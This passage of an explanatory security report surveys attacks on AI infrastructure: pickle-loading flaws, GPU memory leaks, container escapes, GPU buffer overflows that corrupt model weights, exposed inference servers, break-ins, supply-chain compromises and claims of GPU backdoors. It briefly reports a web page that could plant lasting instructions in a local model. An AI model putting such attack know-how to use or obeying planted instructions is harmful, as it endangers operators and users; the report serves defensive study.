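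People who still need pickle files can use restricted loading. In PyTorch, the *weights_only* setting lets pickle rebuild only tensors and a short list of other approved types. This is much safer than ordinary loading, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code even with the setting on. The flaw affected versions up to 2.5.1, including for many people who had followed the standard advice to use the setting, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. Restricted loading also has to accept tensors, so it does not by itself prevent problems like vLLM's malformed sparse tensors.

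Scanners look for dangerous instructions in a pickle file before anyone loads it. They have to recognise every function an attacker might use, and Python has many. Versions of the scanner picklescan before 0.0.29 missed a function that could run code, according to CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer security centre. A list of permitted functions is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the program then refuses any function its developers did not anticipate.

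Memory-safe languages such as Rust check bounds automatically. They would normally turn an out-of-bounds write like the one in llama.cpp into an error, although the error could still stop the server. They do not prevent logic errors. The pickle flaws were in programs written in Python, which is largely memory-safe, and Triton's failure to check who owned a memory area could have happened in any language. A server written in a safe language may also call older libraries written in unsafe ones, as vLLM does when it decodes video.

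Authentication can stop strangers from reaching dangerous code. Nvidia's fix for TensorRT-LLM uses an HMAC, a short value calculated from the message and a secret key, which the receiver can check before decoding the message. However, if the server still uses pickle, an attacker who steals the key can run code on every machine that accepts it. Replacing pickle removes that danger, but without authentication the server might still give strangers its data, so operators need both changes.

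Network separation limits which machines can connect. It was the main protection available to LMCache operators in the nine days before the fix. JFrog advised keeping the server on a local address or a trusted network. The Hacker News notes that a firewall reduces the risk but does not remove it, because any machine that can still connect can run code.

### Which flaws become public

A disclosure with a fix from the maintainers is strong evidence that a flaw existed, but much weaker evidence of how many servers were at risk, since many of these flaws required an optional feature or a particular network setting. GCVE's record for the Transformers flaw includes a May 2026 assessment that lists no exploitation, but attacks of this kind could easily go unnoticed.

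Almost all the software discussed here is open-source, partly because researchers can read its code and test it on their own computers without asking permission. Oligo could trace the code copied between servers because the files were public. If a company had copied the same code into a closed-source server, outsiders would probably not have found it. A company that runs its own service can also fix a flaw without publishing a CVE, because customers have nothing to install. The lack of CVEs for a closed AI service is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

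Popular projects receive more attention because a flaw in them affects more people. Bug bounties, which pay researchers for finding flaws, can also draw attention. The Transformers record links to a bounty report on huntr, a site for reporting flaws in AI software, and a huntr researcher found the ONNX flaw. Once someone finds a serious flaw, others may look for more in the same place, which might partly explain the run of reports about llama.cpp's RPC server.

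Many of the companies that publish these reports also sell security products, and Oligo and Protect AI promote theirs in the same articles. Selling these products gives the companies a reason to emphasise the worst outcome, as Pluto Security did with its figure of 232 million downloads. However, the maintainers' fixes confirm that most of the underlying flaws were real.

The date of a disclosure can also be misleading, because the fix may have come months earlier. Hugging Face fixed Transformers in March 2026, the CVE record appeared in May, and SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported Pluto Security's disclosure on 4 June. Users who updated promptly were safe for three months before the news, but nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

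## Disclosed flaws: leaks and escapes between users of a shared GPU

Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and a single customer rarely keeps one busy all day, so cloud companies often let several customers share a GPU. Each customer then relies on the chip, its driver and the surrounding software to keep their data away from the other customers.

### Ways to share a GPU

Programs can share a GPU by taking turns or by running at the same time, which leaves less of the chip idle. A feature called Multi-Instance GPU can also split some Nvidia data-centre GPUs into hardware partitions, each with its own share of the cores and memory.

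Containers and virtual machines separate customers on the computer that holds the GPU. A container gives a program its own view of the machine's files and processes, but all the containers share one operating system kernel. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the others. Each virtual machine can have a whole GPU or part of one, managed by Nvidia's vGPU software. Operators often combine the two methods, for example by running containers inside a virtual machine.

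Many people can also share one inference server. The GPU then runs a single program for all of them, so it cannot distinguish one person's data from another's.

| Arrangement | What should separate users | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | A page table for each program, and clearing memory between programs | The driver and the whole chip |
| Running at once | A page table for each program | The driver, and parts of the chip at the same moment |
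| Hardware partitions | Separate cores and memory | The driver and the host computer |
| Containers | Separate files and processes | The operating system kernel and the driver |
| Virtual machines | Separate operating systems | The hypervisor, and sometimes the vGPU software |
| One inference server | The server's own code | The program and all its GPU memory |

### Data left behind in memory

When a program finishes, its data may remain in GPU memory, and the next program to receive that memory may be able to read it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes several such leaks, including one that let researchers recover images from other programs. The usual fix is to fill memory with zeros before another program gets it. GPU makers have patched many of these flaws.

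In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a similar flaw that affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw was in local memory, a small, fast workspace inside the chip. To test a GPU, the researchers ran one program that kept writing known values to local memory and another that read local memory without writing to it first. If the second program found the first one's values, the GPU was leaking data between programs.

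Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) shows that an attacker can reconstruct a language model's replies from data leaked by a GPU. It reports that an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a GPU program. For a model with 7 billion weights running on llama.cpp, this added up to about 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct the reply with high precision. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, the reconstruction had some errors, sometimes producing "Facebook" when the model had named a different company. The attacker had to be able to run a program on the victim's GPU.

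AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* rates the flaw as medium severity. AMD's remedy is a new operating mode that clears registers between programs and stops programs from running in parallel, so operators who use it lose one way to share a GPU. Programmers can instead make their GPU code clear local memory when it finishes. The researchers warned that this means changing every piece of GPU code that uses local memory, then checking that the compiler has not removed the clearing instructions. A compiler may remove them because the program never reads the zeros they write.

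### Three flaws in Nvidia's container toolkit

The Nvidia Container Toolkit connects programs inside a container to the GPU's driver, which is outside it. Each time a container starts, part of the toolkit runs on the host computer with high privileges and handles material from the container's image, the files and settings that the container starts from. On many AI cloud services the customer supplies that image, so a mistake in the toolkit can let a customer take over the host.

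CVE-2024-0132 was a race condition in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let an attacker change something after the program checked it but before the program used it. According to AVID, a database of AI flaws, a specially made container image could gain access to the host's files. The flaw affected versions 1.16.1 and earlier in their default configuration. Nvidia released a patch in September 2024, but *容器逃逸*, an article from the Taiwanese news site iThome, reports that it was incomplete at first. The remaining problem became CVE-2025-23359.

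The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had a severity score of 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a privileged helper program in the toolkit inherited settings from the container's image. Those settings could make the helper load code from the image, and that code then had full control of the host. Wiz reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed the flaw, and operators who could not update could turn the helper off.

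A third flaw, CVE-2026-24260, became public in July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes another race condition, which could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Its score is 8.5, partly because the attack is harder to carry out. It affected versions up to 1.19.0 and was fixed in 1.19.1. OffSeq had found no reports of its exploitation by 13 November 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation of the 2025 flaw at the time of its assessment.

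These flaws threaten every customer on a machine because all the containers depend on the same kernel and driver. An attacker who controls the host can read the other customers' files, copy their models and change their weights. Hardware partitions would not help much, because the host's administrator controls the driver that manages them. A firewall would not help much either, because the attack arrives inside an image that the service accepts and runs.

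Wiz says it had already used similar escapes to reach customer data at two cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. It concludes that a container should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but three serious flaws and an incomplete patch in under two years make this good advice.

### Virtual machines and the breach at NHN Cloud

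Virtual machines have had flaws too. According to GCVE, CVE-2024-0085 in Nvidia's vGPU software let unprivileged users carry out privileged operations on the host. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 were in its GPU display driver, and at least one of those in the vGPU software was critical.

Some escapes do not involve the GPU. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a Linux flaw that let a virtual machine read its host's memory on a live service run by the cloud company Vercel. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

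In December 2026 the South Korean company NHN Cloud announced that attackers had used flaws in Nvidia GPU drivers to break into its data centre in Gwangju. They breached containers, reached at least one hypervisor and installed malware. The site serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center*). According to *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), NHN Cloud found signs of communication between some customers' virtual machines and outside systems but has not confirmed that personal data was leaked.

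The breach shows that attackers do use GPU driver flaws against shared AI infrastructure. It is weaker evidence that such flaws let attackers escape from virtual machines, because NHN Cloud has not disclosed which flaws the attackers used or how they moved from the containers to the hypervisor. If the containers ran directly on the hypervisor's computer, rather than in a virtual machine, the attackers may not have needed to escape from one.

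### Buffer overflows in GPU code

Programs that run on the GPU can also have buffer overflows. *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA* (2015) showed that they were possible in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, but found no concrete threat. The tutorial *Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) showed how an overflow could damage a model. An image classifier may store an uploaded image next to its weights in GPU memory, and an oversized image can then overwrite the weights.

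*ShadowScope* (2025) describes a later attack that changed the model's code instead. The attackers exploited a memory flaw to overwrite some of the GPU's kernels with instructions that did nothing. The GPU skipped those kernels' calculations, and the model's predictions became no better than guesses.

Earlier studies had concluded that an overflow could rarely give an attacker control of a GPU program, because GPUs hid the return address (the place where a program resumes after finishing a function) and kept code apart from data. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that neither was reliably true of newer Nvidia GPUs. The compiler sometimes stored the return address near a function's data, where an overflow could change it. The GPUs also lacked several protections that are standard on main processors:

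- They would run data as if it were code.
- They let programs overwrite code in memory.
- They had no stack canaries, secret values placed next to a buffer so that a change to one reveals an overflow.
- Address randomisation had no effect under vGPU. Even without vGPU, one Nvidia library that is useful to attackers always loaded at the same address.

Guo and colleagues then attacked four image classifiers running in a virtual machine with vGPU. They had found no exploitable overflow in the frameworks, so they planted one in a function that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The attacker only had to send an oversized input, but was assumed to know where the model's weights were stored.

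In one version of the attack, the attacker could choose the new weights and made them very large. The other version reused code already on the GPU and gave the attacker no control over the values.

| Model | Original accuracy | 10% of first-layer weights changed to large values | All first-layer weights changed to values the attacker could not choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.83% |
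| VGG-19 | 83.56% | 13.46% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.97% | 58.21% | 65.33% |
| ViT | 93.64% | 0.09% | 88.54% |

When the second version changed only a tenth of the first layer, it did little harm to models other than VGG-19, because the new values happened to be small, like most real weights. Damage from either version would last until someone reloaded the model, since servers keep weights in memory between requests.

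This kind of overflow mainly threatens people who use the same server. Each GPU program has its own page table, so the overflow cannot normally reach another customer's program. It may reach the host, though, because recent Linux kernels and Nvidia drivers can let GPU code use main memory directly. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, presents an attack that exploits this feature.

The experiments show what an attacker could do with an overflow, but not that popular AI frameworks contain one. Guo and colleagues think they probably do, and cite a study that found 13 overflows in 175 common GPU programs. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a tool that searches deep learning frameworks for such errors.

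Nvidia could fix some of the missing protections in software. Its page tables already have a read-only setting, which the driver did not use for code. When Guo and colleagues turned it on, it blocked changes to the code. But preventing data from running as code would require a new setting in the page tables. Guo and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Nvidia in October 2023, and drivers as recent as March 2024 still had them. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) still found an urgent need for better memory protection on GPUs.

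### GIFT: tracking whose data is whose

People who share an inference server need some other protection, because the GPU treats all their data as belonging to one program. In August 2026 Shi and colleagues published GIFT, a system that records who owns each piece of data in GPU memory. They built it to stop attacks like the one that made vLLM greet Bob as Alice.

In GIFT, the inference server is untrusted. Only a small program called the monitor, which runs in its own virtual machine, can use the GPUs. Each user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. The server can still schedule requests and control where data goes without reading it. To run a kernel, the server sends a request to the monitor, which decrypts the inputs, checks who owns them, and either launches the kernel or rejects the request. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key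 before returning it.

Tracking every number through every instruction would be far too slow, since earlier software that did so made GPU programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. Shi and colleagues instead worked out in advance how data moves through 29 families of kernels. Suppose a kernel adds a constant to each number in a table with B rows, one per user, and H columns, then replaces negative results with zero. Tracking each instruction takes 7 × B × H operations. Because no data moves between rows, the monitor only has to check that the constants belong to the model, read the owner of each input row and assign the same owner to the matching output row. That takes 2B + 1 operations. For two users and 4,096 columns, the count falls from 57,344 to 5.

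In the attack on vLLM, Bob's request would have used Alice's stored data. The monitor would detect two owners in one calculation and block it. Copying Alice's data elsewhere first would not help, because the copy would keep her ownership record. The monitor also blocks reads of GPU memory with no recorded owner, which protects data left by earlier requests. It also prevents one kernel from overwriting data while another is reading it.

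GIFT reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on DistServe, a similar server. A stricter version that also uses encrypted GPU computing reduced it by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% when the server used speculative decoding, a method of drafting several tokens ahead. These reductions seem small enough for a commercial service that handles medical or business data.

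GIFT works only if the server never needs to change users' data itself. Someone also has to help write the rules for each new family of kernels, and if a kernel's source code is secret, they have to infer the rules from samples and may miss a leak. GIFT does not cover denial of service, altered answers, or side channels, which reveal data indirectly through clues such as timing. It would therefore not defend against an attacker who only wanted to damage the weights.

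The paper also supports its security claims mostly by reasoning about the design, and it reports no attempts to attack a server protected by GIFT. Shi and colleagues trust Nvidia's CUDA software partly because they found no public CVEs for it in the past decade. This offers limited reassurance because Nvidia lists many flaws under its display driver instead, including the 98 it disclosed in September 2026.

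### Which arrangements have held up

The evidence is strongest against using containers alone to separate customers who do not trust each other. The toolkit flaws let attackers take control of the whole host, and the breach at NHN Cloud began in containers. Virtual machines are a better barrier because an attacker who takes over the operating system inside one still has to get past the hypervisor. Giving each virtual machine a whole GPU also avoids flaws in the software that divides one GPU among several machines.

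Programs that take turns on a GPU are reasonably safe from leaking leftover data to each other if the GPU clears all its memory between programs. Programs that run at the same time are harder to protect, as AMD's remedy for LeftoverLocals suggests. In both cases, keeping programs separate also depends on page tables, which Rowhammer has corrupted on some workstation cards.

None of the flaws described here directly broke a hardware partition. This is only weak evidence in favour of partitions, because researchers may not have tested them as thoroughly. A partition also cannot protect a customer from someone who controls the host, so it works best inside a virtual machine. For very valuable weights, a machine with no other customers is safer than any of these arrangements.

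Sharing one inference server has also proved risky. The vLLM attack and several bugs found by fuzzing mixed up users' data without an escape from a container or virtual machine. Giving every chatbot user a separate GPU would be far too expensive, so their privacy will continue to depend on the server's code or on an added check such as GIFT.

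## Field observations: exposed AI servers and the attacks on them

Laboratory tests and disclosed flaws show which attacks are possible, but researchers use field observations to learn which ones happen. They scan the internet for servers that strangers can reach, set up decoy servers to record what strangers try, and investigate break-ins.

### Counting exposed servers

In September 2026 the company Mysterium VPN reported 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests) that anyone on the internet could reach. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses requests without a password or key.

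The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone. Many AI programs show a web page to any visitor but require a login before doing anything useful, and a scan that checks only for HTTP-level access control could miss that login. Mysterium also sells a privacy and security product, so it has a commercial reason to make exposure sound alarming.

An academic scan by Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found large differences between programs that run or support language models. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 such programs, recognising each by clues such as its usual port number or the title of its web page. In April 2025 they found 320,102 services, almost nine times Mysterium's later total. They then sent requests without a login to a sample of services for each of 13 programs.

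About 80% of the sampled Ollama services responded, but fewer than 3% of the vLLM, Open WebUI and Jan services did. Weighting each program's rate by its number of services gives a response rate of about 43% overall, and about 5% for the 12 programs other than Ollama. The services that did not respond may have required a login or gone offline since FOFA listed them.

Even counts of Ollama servers alone differ widely. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 over 293 days. *OllamaDrama* (2026) cites another long study and a search of Shodan, an index similar to FOFA. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a scan by the security company Rapid7.

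| Count | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou and colleagues, using FOFA | Listed as of 20 April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Long study cited in *OllamaDrama* | 362 days | 152,137 |
| Shodan search cited in *OllamaDrama* | One search | Nearly 20,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The totals in the long studies include every address observed over the whole study. In SentinelOne's study, 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of 23,000 produced most of the sightings. Some of the others were probably the same home computers under new addresses. A stranger could therefore probably reach thousands or low tens of thousands of Ollama servers on a given day.

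Totals also depend on what counts as AI software. Censys counted 267,915 servers with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% in nine months (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). More than two-fifths of them ran n8n, which began as a general tool for automating office tasks. Censys, which also sells security products, notes that exposure alone does not prove a server is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it.

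### Missing servers and decoys

Scans miss servers on private networks and can miss those on unusual ports. For one scan, the security company Intruder chose targets by searching public records of web certificates for names that suggested an AI server, so it would miss AI servers whose names gave no such hint.

Scans can also overcount exposed servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one web domain that resolved to only two IP addresses. They attributed such clusters to automated, template-based hosting, but decoys that imitate many AI programs might look similar.

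Scanning companies try to filter out decoys, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that these filters can mistake decoys for real devices and vice versa. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of about 150,000 industrial control systems in which roughly one in five was a decoy or otherwise anomalous. The share among AI servers could be quite different, but if it were the same, Mysterium's total would fall to about 29,000.

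### What strangers try

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated badly configured LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

Most of this traffic was reconnaissance. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for information such as lists of models and software versions, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request to generate output. There were therefore far fewer serious attacks than requests.

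Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and attempts to run commands, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). Decoys are good evidence of what attackers want, but not of how often they succeed against production servers.

Rapid7 checked the model lists of the 7,675 real servers for traces of intruders. Ollama's interface has no login, so anyone who can reach a server can add models to its list. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the servers, or 54.8%. Some entries had names that looked like markers left by automated tools, and others showed that the server had loaded a model from a stranger's address. Some markers from June were still there in November.

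On 55 servers, the entries contained coded paths to sensitive files, such as password files. Cornelißen points out that this does not prove the attackers obtained those files. A clean list does not prove a server is safe either, because a visitor can delete entries.

Some operators set a password but leave it at a publicly known value. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). An attacker could take control of those gateways without exploiting a software flaw.

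### Three break-ins that Microsoft investigated

LiteLLM passes requests from a company's applications to AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It often stores the company's keys for all of them (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes three break-ins that Microsoft investigated, one at a LiteLLM gateway and two at other AI programs.

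Microsoft (2026) is highly confident that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway. The activity it observed is consistent with a known pair of flaws. One lets a logged-in user run commands, and the other, in a web library called Starlette, can let someone without credentials bypass the login.

Once inside, the attackers copied keys and passwords from the gateway's settings. They used one of those passwords to open its database, where they took more keys and details of the models the gateway used. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed other criminals' mining software. Finally, they added their own login key so they could return.

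The second victim ran RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers first made the server contact an outside address, and several days later they ran code on the server. Microsoft could not tell which flaw they had used. The attackers changed RAGFlow's code so that it sent them a copy of each new provider key a user entered. If the copying failed, the altered code hid the error and RAGFlow kept running as usual. There was no sign of mining.

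The third victim ran Kestra, a program for automating tasks. The attackers probably used CVE-2026-49869, which let them skip the login and create a task that ran their commands. They looked for secrets belonging to other containers on the machine and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

Each of the three cases involves a single victim, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. They are still strong evidence of what attackers do, because Microsoft could follow the attackers' commands on the machines.

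### The ShadowRay campaigns

Ray, a program for spreading jobs over many machines, has no login by design, and its job interface runs any code it receives. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of exposed Ray servers over about seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the servers and obtained passwords and cloud keys.

The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, is tagged "disputed" because Ray's developers say operators should run Ray only on a trusted network. Some security scanners skip disputed entries, so a company could have an exposed Ray server and receive no warning. In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised Ray clusters to find and attack others.

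### Compromised packages

An attacker who tampers with a software package can reach machines that no internet scan would find, because the victims install the package themselves. In December 2024, attackers got into the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, and published versions that mined cryptocurrency.

In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, then published infected LiteLLM packages, according to G DATA's *Supply Chain Attack on AI Infrastructure* (2026). The packages were available for only about 40 minutes. The attackers stole keys, tokens and passwords, and used some of them to spread malicious code further.

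The number of victims is uncertain. G DATA says that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the packages. Palmer puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at almost 100,000 a month, which would be only about 93 in 40 minutes. Palmer's figure is probably far too low, but G DATA's is a guess at the upper end. As with the Transformers flaw, download counts would overstate the number of victims.

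The attackers were attacking a series of software developers' tools, including LiteLLM, which was valuable because of the keys it held. Trend Micro found that the wider campaign did not specifically target AI.

### What the intruders took

Computing power is the easiest resource for attackers to turn into money. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reports that attackers also used gateways linked to Amazon's AI service to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders can also use the models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them in further attacks.

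Credentials may be worth more than the server they were stolen from. A model provider's key lets a thief use expensive models at the victim's expense, and a database password gives access to other data. Attackers stole keys, among other things, in the LiteLLM and RAGFlow break-ins, ShadowRay, and the LiteLLM package attack.

Some evidence also suggests that people misuse the contents of prompts. In a test, the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers, and someone later tried to use some of them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. The test revealed a breach or misuse, but a provider's own staff could have been responsible.

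Theft of weights is less prominent in these cases, probably in part because most exposed Ollama servers run models that anyone can download for free. SentinelOne found that the most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. An attacker would gain much more by stealing a company's private model.

Microsoft doesn't mention altered answers in any of its three impact assessments. The RAGFlow break-in came closest, because the attackers changed the application's code to collect keys and kept it running normally. The same access would probably have let them change the answers users received.

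The traces on Ollama servers are harder to interpret. Rapid7 found 1,190 servers listing models with names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", presumably small models that someone had renamed. Adding a model does not change the answers of the models already there, but a visitor who replaced a model with another of the same name would change the answers of any application that used it. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so its scan could not have detected such a replacement.

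Researchers have also described ways to alter a local model, though nobody is known to have used them in an attack. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports one in which a web page could plant lasting instructions in a model on the visitor's computer.

### The share of flaws that attackers exploit

Attackers use only a small proportion of disclosed flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them. The two further LiteLLM flaws that Palmer describes are more typical, in that Palmer reports no attacks that used them. They could let any user take over a gateway, and version 1.83.9 fixes them.

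The 1.4% figure is an average over all software, including flaws in obscure programs and flaws that require access to the machine, so it does not measure an operator's chance of being attacked. A flaw that strangers can reach in a program that holds valuable keys is much more attractive to attackers. One flaw can also lead to thousands of break-ins, and attackers can take over an open Ollama server or a gateway with an example password without exploiting any flaw.

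The percentage also covers only exploitation that somebody noticed. CISA's public catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, but attackers may still have exploited a flaw that isn't listed.

### Why altered answers might go unreported

Mining slows a machine down and raises its electricity or cloud bill, and a stolen key produces unexpected charges. An altered answer may leave no such sign. Language models and classifiers make mistakes anyway, so a user who notices a wrong answer will usually blame the model. Many operators could not check later because they do not keep the weights, software and inputs that produced each answer.

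Even an operator who discovered the tampering might not disclose it. Data-protection law can require a company to report a breach of personal data, but a wrong label on a photograph of a road sign may not fall under any such rule.

These are good reasons to expect some tampering to stay hidden if it happens, but they are not evidence that it happens. Suppose each incident has a one in 20 chance of becoming public. If there had been 20 incidents, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so having no reports would be unsurprising. It should still make 20 hidden incidents seem somewhat less likely than before, because having no reports would be certain if there had been no incidents. With 100 incidents, the chance of hearing about none would be only about 0.6%.

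The attackers in these cases mostly wanted money, which they can make from almost any victim by mining cryptocurrency or selling stolen keys. Changing a model's answers helps an attacker only if they know who relies on those answers and would gain from a particular mistake, as a fraudster or a hostile state might. Such an attacker would probably choose a few valuable systems, which are unlikely to be among the thousands of open Ollama servers that scans find.

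## Field observations: claims of trojans in GPUs on sale

A hardware trojan might leave no traces until its trigger fires, unlike a server intruder, who usually leaves some, such as altered files or new login keys. An owner could therefore use a GPU for years without learning that it contained a trojan. To show publicly that a GPU on sale contains one, someone would have to identify a circuit that should not be there and demonstrate what it does. When China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors in 2025, its stated grounds did not include such evidence.

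### The dispute over the H20

The H20 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". According to TRT World, the regulator's two main grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator also asked Nvidia for supporting documents.

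Accounts differ on whether the accusation was specific to the H20. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asserted a backdoor vulnerability in the H20. In TRT World's English version, the claim about mature technology covers Nvidia's chips in general, and the H20 appears only in the request for an explanation. Either way, the regulator's two grounds were statements by Americans, not a test of an H20.

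Some Americans had said such things. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who designed chips during his scientific career, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* adds that Foster thought much of the technology already existed, sometimes inside Nvidia's chips. These statements gave the regulator a reason to ask. But a plan to require these functions is poor evidence that chips already have them, and a chip can contain the parts needed for tracking without anyone using them for that purpose.

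Nvidia denied the accusation. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Fortune (2025) reports. Nvidia's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its example is the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The statement makes a good argument against building a backdoor but gives no evidence about the H20's circuits. Nvidia knows those circuits better than anyone, but it would lose a great deal by admitting to a backdoor.

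China's later trade decisions don't establish whether its officials feared a backdoor. In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the H200, another Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Lawfare describes China as both approving and limiting imports of advanced US chips. Officials might have feared a backdoor and still approved purchases because they needed the computing power, or they might have restricted imports only to help Chinese chipmakers.

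### Four things that "backdoor" can mean

The word "backdoor" covers several possibilities that call for different evidence:

| Possibility | Who knows about it | Example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed control feature | The maker and its customers | A tool for monitoring GPUs | The maker's documentation |
| Undisclosed control feature | The maker | A secret remote shutdown | Internal design files, or a test that activates it |
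| Accidental flaw | Nobody, until someone finds it | Memory prone to Rowhammer | A test that others can repeat |
| Hardware trojan | Whoever inserted it | The prototypes described earlier | A malicious circuit and its effect |

Later, in December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describes it as a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. In its own statement, Nvidia distinguishes optional software that the user controls, which it accepts, from controls hardwired into the chip, which it does not. Fleet Intelligence appears to be the kind it accepts.

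An undisclosed feature can be hard to tell from a trojan. A hidden circuit for factory testing would not normally count as a trojan, although an attacker might misuse it. A kill switch that a maker secretly planned to use against its customers probably would count. The two circuits could look alike, so an investigator might need company documents, or evidence of someone using the circuit, to establish its purpose.

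A working exploit does not prove that a GPU contains a trojan, because accidental flaws can give an attacker as much control as a deliberate backdoor might. The Rowhammer attacks gave researchers full control of computers through their GPUs, although nobody had planted anything in the memory.

### US plans to check where chips are

The tracking proposals that the Chinese regulator cited have come closer to becoming law. According to wtfvote.us' record of the main bill, the *Chip Security Act*, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The bill is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China.

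It does not prescribe one technology. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and "pings", in which a GPU signals its location when it comes online (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists all of these). One way to make a ping hard to fake is to measure the delay. A trusted server sends a random number, the GPU signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d satisfies

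d ≤ c × t ÷ 2,

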